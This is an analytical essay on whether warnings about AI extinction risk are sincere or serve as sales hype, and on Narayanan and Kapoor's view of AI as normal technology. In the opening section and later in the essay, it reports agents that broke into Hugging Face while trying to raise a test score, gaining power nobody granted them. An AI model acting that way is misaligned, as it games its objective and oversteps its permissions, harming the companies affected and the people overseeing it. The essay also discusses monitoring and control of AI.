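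Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave critics a more exact word, criti-hype, which he defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Richard Seymour's 2026 Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*). A seller says a technology will transform the world, a critic agrees but says the change will be terrible, and the public hears from both that the technology is enormously powerful. Vinsel's complaint seems to have been mainly about the critics. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* gives the title of his essay as "You're Doing it Wrong", and NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay, from 2024, in which he criticises academics for studying newly hyped technologies that are not yet in wide use. Seymour applies the word to the people who build the technology, which is a more serious accusation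 because it implies more than the gullibility of an academic who repeats a sales claim.

A warning is only criti-hype if the claim behind it is inflated, so Seymour has to argue that AI could not really escape control and kill people. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goal are describing a regularity in its output, and such a description cannot cause the model to protect itself or gather resources. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to raise a test score, and they took harmful steps to do so. The harm to the company did not depend on whether they wanted anything in the human sense. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it suggests that Seymour's argument about goals cannot settle whether AI could escape control and kill people.

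### How a company could gain

The simplest accusation is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power to customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle someone's work emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the companies need to make such large claims because their spending only pays off if people adopt AI in every part of their lives.

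The warnings are mostly about a product that nobody can buy yet, which weakens the charge. Coxon said that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger called the risk from them low. A customer who believes their warnings that a future superintelligence may be deadly learns nothing about whether today's Claude can manage an inbox. Serazio's own research also fits the charge badly. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies' television commercials show AI doing things such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter.

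The commercials may make AI feel familiar while the warnings make it seem powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that talk of existential risk drives adoption by drawing attention to the systems that the speakers want to contain. It gives no figures, but a survey experiment could supply some by showing a warning to a random subset of buyers and asking all the buyers, including those who saw no warning, what they would pay.

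Talk of danger could more plausibly support a company's valuation than its sales, because investors, unlike customers, are paying for the company's future. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that normal business measures may seem irrelevant to a company that is building humanity's last invention. He thinks this explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media in September 2026, connected the warnings to share sales. Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards stock market listings while spending huge amounts of cash, much of it borrowed, on data centres, and excitement about their products would help them sell shares. The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a contract to define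 AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

A warning of extinction need not put investors off, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose investors think a company has a 5% chance of building AGI and would be worth $20 trillion if it did, so that the prospect is worth $1 trillion today. A senior researcher then warns that AGI is near and has a 10% chance of killing everybody. If investors raise the chance of success to 6% and subtract a tenth for the risk of extinction, the prospect is worth $1.08 trillion, $80 billion more than before. But the warning may persuade a legislature to regulate AGI, and rules that cut the eventual profits by 10% would more than cancel the gain.

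Governments have paid for this kind of promise before. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the hope of general advances in AI, partly because it was anxious about Japan. The programme failed by its own standards. It shows how a distant goal and a foreign rival can persuade a government to spend money, though it involved no warnings about the machines themselves.

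Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to protect themselves, the most popular version of the charge. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, a government might trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it. Less drastic rules can have a similar effect because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 20% if it were $100 million.

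Rules that apply only to the largest models favour small companies, which are exempt. O'Sullivan says that President Biden's executive order on AI applied its heaviest requirements to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. So a law's thresholds are better evidence of whether it reflects regulatory capture than speeches in its favour.

O'Sullivan himself makes nearly the opposite accusation. He thinks the companies use talk of catastrophe to fend off oversight, and that the role they have taken on requires "minimal regulation". If a critic treats a company's support for regulation as proof of capture and its opposition as proof of evasion, no behaviour could contradict the critic's theory. The two accusations are compatible only if they concern different rules. A company might welcome duties that apply to hypothetical future systems and resist those that apply to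 what it sells now, such as software that monitors warehouse workers. Researchers can check this against lobbying records.

Bremmer adds another motive for wanting a slowdown. Companies are struggling to finance and build data centres, and local opposition is growing. A company that can't get enough computing power will slow down anyway, so it loses little from a general slowdown, which would also keep better-supplied rivals from pulling ahead. If this motive is important, the companies with the worst shortages should be the most eager for a slowdown.

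The inevitability argument is about authority more than money. On O'Sullivan's account, executives say that AGI is coming whatever anybody does, which leaves only the question of who builds it. The company that has warned most gravely of the danger then looks like the most responsible choice. Its executives become "humanity's reluctant guardians", and the public loses its chance to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". The AI Now Institute adds that the argument gives governments an excuse to do nothing, since another company would build AGI if this one didn't.

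O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. But the quarrel was over honesty, not a particular danger, so the episode is poor evidence of what anyone believed. It strongly supports the more important half of his argument, that a board with the formal power to restrain the company could not use it.

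By late 2026 the executives' statements fitted the inevitability argument less well. Wang called the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy", and Amodei asked for a law that would let the authorities block a model. Someone who wanted to keep the decision for his own company would be unlikely to ask for that. But Amodei also thinks a full global pause is unlikely, so he still treats the arrival of very powerful AI as more or less settled, which would leave the public to decide on its speed and conditions.

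### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the charge on 15 October 2026. He is not neutral, since he wrote a well-known AI forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites. He lists three motives that commentators say companies have for the warnings: to make their product sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, and to capture regulators. He calls all three explanations "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

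Alexander's first reason is that experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also names people who left the companies. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions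 when he left Anthropic.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence that outsiders worry as much as company staff, because a survey mostly of academics cannot by itself show how the two groups compare. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but his own account makes clear that Hinton worked at Google until May 2023. Hinton belongs with the people who left such companies, and as one of them he supports Alexander's argument.

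Outsiders can have interests too. O'Sullivan points out that donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have paid for much research on AI risk, and that young researchers follow money and prestige. If he is right, funding may partly explain why some academics worry. But that influence would come from a philanthropic movement, so it does not support the claim that companies spread the worry to sell AI. LeCun's case shows another weakness in arguments from interest. A man who sells AI gains if people think it is safe, and his critics say he also gains if they think it is deadly, so we cannot predict what he will say from his interests alone.

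Alexander's second reason is that the executives held these views before they had companies. His main example is Amodei, who he says began discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. A summary of a strategy meeting, published by MIRI (2014), then a small institute working on the control of future AI, supports the date. The meeting took place on 27 October 2013, and the summary lists Amodei as a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

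But Alexander goes too far when he says that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings". The transcript from MIRI (2014) opens with Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explaining that he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about the institute's strategy. Early in the discussion, Amodei doubts that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how its perception worked, though he grants that it might be. The summary names him in six disagreements, and he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky in all of them. For instance, Yudkowsky worried about a class of failures that Amodei and Steinhardt found implausible. His example was an AI that is told to produce smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI that only answers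 questions.

Amodei's views in 2017 were closer to his present ones. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, interviewed him when he was a researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 55 staff. Alexander quotes him accurately on his work in the safety team, which included some thought about how to get AI organisations to cooperate. Amodei told Wiblin that he could see no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. He called this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and rejected the view that it was the default. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He also said he was not trying to slow AI down.

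That same month he gave another interviewer a similarly calm account. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that he thought the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems and could proceed like any other work in machine learning. By 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down. His financial interests had changed, but so had the evidence. In 2017 OpenAI was trying to train agents on Flash racing games, and in 2026 its agents broke into companies. Someone with no financial stake could have changed his mind for the same reason.

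The argument that the worry predates the companies has another problem. Seymour writes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. If that is right, the warnings helped to create the company. So although Amodei's early statements show that he did not invent his concern for a share sale, the concern may still have brought in money.

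Alexander's third reason is that such plots "would be incredibly dumb". This seems right, since warnings of extinction can frighten customers, give opponents of data centres a new argument and provide quotations for anyone who later sues the company. Tobacco and asbestos firms spent decades denying that their products killed people. Arms manufacturers do advertise how deadly their weapons are, but their customers want deadly weapons.

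Still, this is the weakest of his three reasons. Tobacco's danger did not make cigarettes more useful, whereas an AI that could take over the world would have to be extraordinarily capable. Anthropic's delay did not drive investors away, so it is hard to argue that warnings are obviously ruinous. He is also arguing against a deliberate plot, which the better critics do not allege.

### A belief can be sincere and pay well

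Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio writes that the risks of AI can be real, as can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale, and he calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". Bremmer thinks the leaders of AI companies exaggerate real risks, some strategically and others without noticing. Evidence that these people are sincere answers the commentators who accuse them of bad faith, but sincere warnings could still serve as a sales pitch.

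A sincere belief about AGI can still serve a company's interests. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to start a company to build it, and would have trouble raising billions to do so. Investors therefore back founders who believe it is close, and the industry's most prominent people will believe this whether or not it is true. An executive with many honest opinions about AI will probably repeat the ones the board likes. People also find it easier to believe that their company should build a dangerous technology when they own part of the company.

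None of this makes the warnings false. A firm that sells fire alarms profits when people worry about fires, and houses do burn down. Amodei's 2017 comparison is out of date, though, because his company now also sells the technology that the warnings are about.

The speaker's sincerity also matters more to some of these accusations than to others. If warnings raise sales or share prices, they do so whatever the speaker believes. A rule that drives small competitors out of business does the same damage even if it was meant only to improve safety. The inevitability argument may even be stronger against a sincere executive, since someone who believes that only he can be trusted with AGI is harder to dislodge than a cynic. In practice, the accusations justify only giving insiders less weight on matters that outsiders can't check, such as how close AGI is, and more on matters they can, such as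 whether agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How well each explanation fits

An observation supports one explanation over another to the extent that it would be more likely if that explanation were true. Suppose that 2% of employees who feared extinction would resign and give up a fortune to warn the public, but only 0.1% of those who did not fear it would. Such resignations would be rare in both groups, but twenty times as likely among those who feared extinction. If an observation is about equally likely under both explanations, it is useless for choosing between them, however suspicious it looks.

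The table compares three explanations for the warnings. The people who warn may be sincere and indifferent to the profit. They may issue warnings they don't believe for profit. Or they may believe the warnings and let the profit affect when and how they speak. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Observation | Sincere only | Promotional only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees give up equity to warn | Likely for a few | Very unlikely | Likely for a few |
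| Executives warn as a share sale approaches | Fairly likely, as they would warn at any time | Very likely | Very likely |
| A company supports a bill that would restrict it | Likely | Likely if rivals would suffer more or the bill will probably fail; otherwise unlikely | Likely, with lobbying over the details |
| A company delays its own model | Likely | Likely if the delay is cheap; otherwise unlikely | Likely, especially if the delay is cheap |

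Lost equity is the best evidence in the table against this charge. Kokotajlo faced losing $2 million when he refused to sign, which is hard to explain as marketing. But the resignations are evidence only about the people who resigned. Coxon's departure doesn't show whether executives who stayed and kept their shares believe the same things.

The timing of the share sales is much weaker evidence of a sales pitch than critics suppose. Amodei published one of his two essays on pacing before Anthropic's listing and the other after it, as a promoter might. But he had also warned in January, signed the extinction statement in 2023, and talked about the danger in 2017. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation happened in the same months as the preparations for the share sales, and either would have given a sincere executive a reason to speak.

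Amodei's proposals for legislation do not look much like regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a single federal law that overrides the states and limits its liability, and Amodei rejects both protections. But his call for tighter limits on China's chips would help every American developer. Publishing an essay risks little until Congress drafts a bill, and what Anthropic's lobbyists say about the draft will be better evidence of the company's motives than the essay.

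Outsiders find it hard to judge why a company delays a model because they seldom know how much it loses by waiting. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been sincerely cautious, but the fuss also made the model famous. Anthropic loses more by waiting because its rivals are close. On Bremmer's theory, though, a company that was waiting for chips could have called the wait a safety measure. An evaluator inside the company could find out whether the chips for the next model were sitting idle.

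### Evidence that would tell them apart

A costly commitment is convincing only if an insincere company would not make it. An insincere company would make it only if the gains in publicity and share price exceeded the cost. A sincere company also values averting the danger, so it would accept a loss up to that value. The commitment therefore distinguishes the two only if it loses money, but less than a sincere company would accept.

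Anthropic's delay may fail this test, since the rise in its share price that day could well exceed the cost of waiting six weeks. A promise to keep a finished model off the market until outside evaluators approve it, whatever competitors do, would pass easily if breaking it carried a large fine. It matters that this promise binds only the company that makes it, because a promise to slow down if everybody else does requires nothing of the company until everybody else agrees, and a rule that binds the whole industry may leave the company's position intact or improve it.

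Internal documents would be more direct evidence. If a company's marketing plan proposed talking about extinction to win business customers, the promotional explanation would be close to proven for that company. Executives giving very different forecasts to different audiences would also be strong evidence, for example if they told Congress that AGI might be two years away but told their finance department to plan for twenty.

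The little that is known about private conversations counts against the view that the warnings are purely promotional. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. This account depends on one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, but it suggests that at least one faction worried about the danger in private, and that Brockman, who cared about the money, saw no commercial use for the worry.

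Coxon's remark that executives sound calmer in the press than in private is also evidence against the charge. If talk of doom were mainly a way to sell AI, we would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private. But Coxon worked at only two of the companies, and he had already decided that they were acting irresponsibly. Board papers and investor presentations from 2026 would show whether what he heard was representative.

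## The view that AGI is the wrong thing to prepare for

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, yet they think preparing for AGI is a mistake. They argue that AI changes society when people put it to use, which takes decades, so no event in a laboratory will be the moment everyone should have prepared for. Their argument does not depend on doubting the sincerity of people who warn about AGI.

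Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", and the word "normal" has confused readers ever since. In a guide published that September in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Such technologies often have effects that nobody foresaw. For example, most observers did not expect flattering chatbots to draw some users into delusions, while the AI-manipulated elections that many people predicted did not materialise.

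### From a new method to a changed economy

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan describes four stages in the development and adoption of AI, using programming as his example. First, researchers develop a capability, such as a language model that writes code. Second, companies build a product around it, such as a coding agent. Third, early adopters learn to use the product well. Many programmers at first accepted whatever the agent wrote, then learned to supervise it more closely. Finally, organisations, occupations and laws adapt to the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

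Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. It took them 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which they sent power to wherever a machine needed it and laid out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for staff to be disappointed in the same way.

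A better model would not speed up adoption much if the main obstacles are outside the model. New medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly someone thinks of them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Hospitals also have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, includes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of that failure. The same group produced AI 2027, a rival forecast in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

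Users most often complain that AI is unreliable, so Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70%, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other fails unpredictably, so it will complete five tasks in a row only about 17% of the time. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. The team found that accuracy rose dramatically across models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

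AI might still spread faster than electricity did, since it needs no new wiring and reaches users over the internet. ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that having access to a product is different from working with it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

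These figures are good evidence that access alone changes little, but they come from a time when the products were much weaker. The comparison with factories is also incomplete, because the owner of a steam-powered building had to rebuild it, whereas a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older companies. Regulation would slow such a company in fields such as medicine, but not in advertising or software.

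*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is logically correct, so Narayanan and Kapoor also need the claim that obstacles outside the laboratory will keep holding AI back as it improves.

### Why they reject AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the world at once. They think people would argue about whether AGI had arrived, and that the economy would look much the same right afterward.

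People disagree about how to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at economically valuable work, which depends on society as well as on the system. For instance, an AI cannot do everything a medical researcher does if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. The rest use test scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful. So a company's announcement that it has built AGI would not be enough for a business to decide what to buy or a government to decide what to regulate.

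This argument is convincing about AGI but doesn't apply to every capability threshold. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be dangerous from the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A government can therefore use a test for one specific danger to decide when to act, even if no test for AGI can serve that purpose.

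They also think that people who fear AGI confuse capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system's power depends on what people connect it to. They cite Amodei's description of "powerful AI", which includes both proving theorems, a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if somebody permits it. They say people can keep AI as a tool and refuse to let it act without oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to want this anyway, and regulation to compel those that don't.

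The break-in at Hugging Face is a serious problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents used their capabilities to acquire power that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had built the test environment badly and that engineers can build a better one. But in September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which looks too confident after the events of July 2026.

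Recursive self-improvement could also undermine their view. Narayanan argues that it is distinct from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and that none of these guarantees any of the others. An AI that "built its successor" might only have tried thousands of small changes and kept those that raised a score, which software has done for years, or it might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who work on AI. He expects the first sooner, because AI is much better at work that a computer can check. He also thinks that some problems have limits that no intelligence can remove. For example, nobody will predict next year's weather precisely, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast.

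Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that experiments could refute. They think AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and they want early warning systems for it. Amodei and Wang worry about the same thing, so the two sides disagree less than the word "normal" suggests. A government could reject AGI as a milestone and still watch closely for an AI that speeds up AI research.

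### Resilience instead of prohibition

In May 2026 the two men turned to policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They say Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

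Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary legislation. They do not rule out such measures, but they ask for stronger reasons for the more extraordinary ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that prohibition would not work for long. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and rivals match the leading models within months. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), then paid access to the best closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares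 would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure but think they create a delay of only a few months.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have governments invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster, without a ban on computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed human experts for years. Although anyone could download them, defenders gained because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI models to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. To prevent biological attacks, they want sellers of synthetic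 DNA to screen orders better and authorities to track access to dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Relying on resilience is difficult because defences have to spread through society too. If institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, hospitals will probably be slow to repair their software as well, while an attacker can use a new model the day it is released. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early years of the internet, and they expect poorly defended institutions to be at real risk again. They concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. They also accept that temporary limits on access could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience suits harms that a society can recover from, such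 as stolen data. It is less reassuring against an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions, and it offers little to someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone.

### The separate doubt that AGI is near

Other critics say that current methods will not produce AGI soon. People often confuse this with the normal technology view, but each can be true without the other. Narayanan agrees that AGI is "already here" in one sense, since he thinks today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades without further improvement. He and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so the model's quality was not evidence for or against their view.

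Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent AGI were far off, and he blames the people who made them for speeding up the AI race. He includes a list of technical doubts that he drafted in the summer of 2025. He wrote that language models failed at simple instructions such as telling the time, invented facts, made illegal moves in chess and had no stable model of the world, and that nobody had a principled solution. He thought it absurd to expect all of these problems to be solved within two or three years.

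But Marcus thinks preparation for AGI should start now. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and writes that "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that a system cannot reach human-level intelligence by learning to predict text, because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. In November 2026 TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get nearly everything they read through AI. Someone with this fear would prepare by spreading control of AI widely, and might see a licensing scheme for powerful models as part of the danger.

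Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to *AGI's ETA*, a short notice from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. He worries more about a society that hands over so much of its thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence". This could happen with existing models.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 settles

Recent results have made several of Marcus's doubts out of date. In his 2025 draft he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete scientists or technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Levent Alpoge's Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November 2026. Marcus's examples of basic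 errors came from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. His more general complaint that models are impressive but unreliable is better supported, since the International AI Safety Report 2026 and Narayanan's team both found something similar.

Marcus also wrote that he could hardly find a domain in which language models worked without human intervention. In May 2026 Google said a team of its agents had built an entire operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues were sceptical, because the single prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. Still, they counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

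Narayanan also told his audience in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of insight in science, though he called his explanations for this hypotheses. The Riemann proof appeared four months later. How much it counts against his view of creativity depends on whether the decisive ideas came from Claude or from Alpoge. Success in mathematics also fits his distinction between work computers can check and work they can't.

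He and his colleagues have also tested AI on work that is harder to check. They gave agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers had already solved but not yet published, and asked those researchers to judge the results. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, gives the August 2026 conclusion that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". This is early evidence from only two case studies, and the next generation of models may do better.

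None of these results measures how far AI has spread through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that evaluating a model does not even show whether products built on it are useful. To find that out, researchers have to look at what people get done with AI's help.

Software engineering offers the best evidence, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it limit how fast developers can release software.

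A simple calculation supports them. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work before AI. Suppose a project took 12 weeks, including four of coding, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The project now takes eight and a half weeks, so a team can finish about 41% more projects in a year. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 50%. The observed 30% is of the same order, although eight times as many lines does not mean that coding is eight times faster. In surveys, the share of time developers spend coding ranges from 9% to 61%, and at the top of that range the same calculation would more than double a team's output.

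The limit holds only as long as people do the rest of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing it, partly because today's agents are too unreliable to go unsupervised and partly because societies can insist on human accountability. The argument from unreliability will weaken if agents improve. Insisting on accountability is a political choice, and a company whose competitors have stopped checking their code will feel pressure to stop as well.

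Layoffs due to AI also appear to be rarer than the headlines suggest. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large cuts to their workforce in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. AI may already be slowing hiring, though. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

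These figures fit the normal technology view, but they are weak evidence against people who expect AGI, because someone who thinks that AI will transform the economy after it automates AI research would also expect modest effects beforehand. The speed at which companies reorganise after a large jump in capability would be better evidence. If most companies in a lightly regulated industry reorganised around the new capability within two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace of change. Little reorganisation after five years would be strong evidence against their opponents' view.

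### Two lists of preparations

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, sets out policies that Kapoor and Narayanan support together with their rivals from AI 2027. Both sides want independent audits, transparency from developers, and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. They also agree that the spread of useful AI through the economy is good.

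The table compares preparations based on the normal technology view with those proposed by people who expect AGI, whose proposals vary widely.

| Preparation | Normal technology view | AGI view | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government monitoring of AI progress, including self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of critical systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
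| Stronger cybersecurity for public institutions | Yes, a priority | Yes | Yes |
| Help for businesses and workers in using AI well | Yes, a priority | Yes, but less urgent | Yes |
| Waiting periods between generations of models | No | Amodei and others | No |
| Chip controls to preserve a national lead | Little value | Amodei and others | No |
| A ban on superintelligence | No | Yudkowsky, Soares and others | No |
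| Rules for digital minds and resources in space | No | MacAskill and Moorhouse | No |

A government could begin with the measures both sides support, such as audits and transparency, without deciding who is right about AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on these by May 2026.

The two lists conflict most over who may use powerful models. Defenders of hospitals and power grids need good models to find weaknesses in their systems, and small institutions may be able to afford only open ones. A strict ban would deny those models to defenders as well as attackers. The protection may be worth that loss if the ban holds for years, but if rivals catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the hospitals will have lost their best chance to prepare.

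## The case against slowing down, and what companies and governments did

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep powerful AI from spreading for long. President Trump and some of the most powerful people in the technology industry think that trying to slow AI down would do harm. They argue that China would take the lead and that people would wait longer for the benefits. They also argue that the feared scenarios are too vague to act on, and that a company frightened by its own models can stop without asking anyone.

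### If America slows down and China doesn't

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former "AI czar", now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In June 2026 he argued against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

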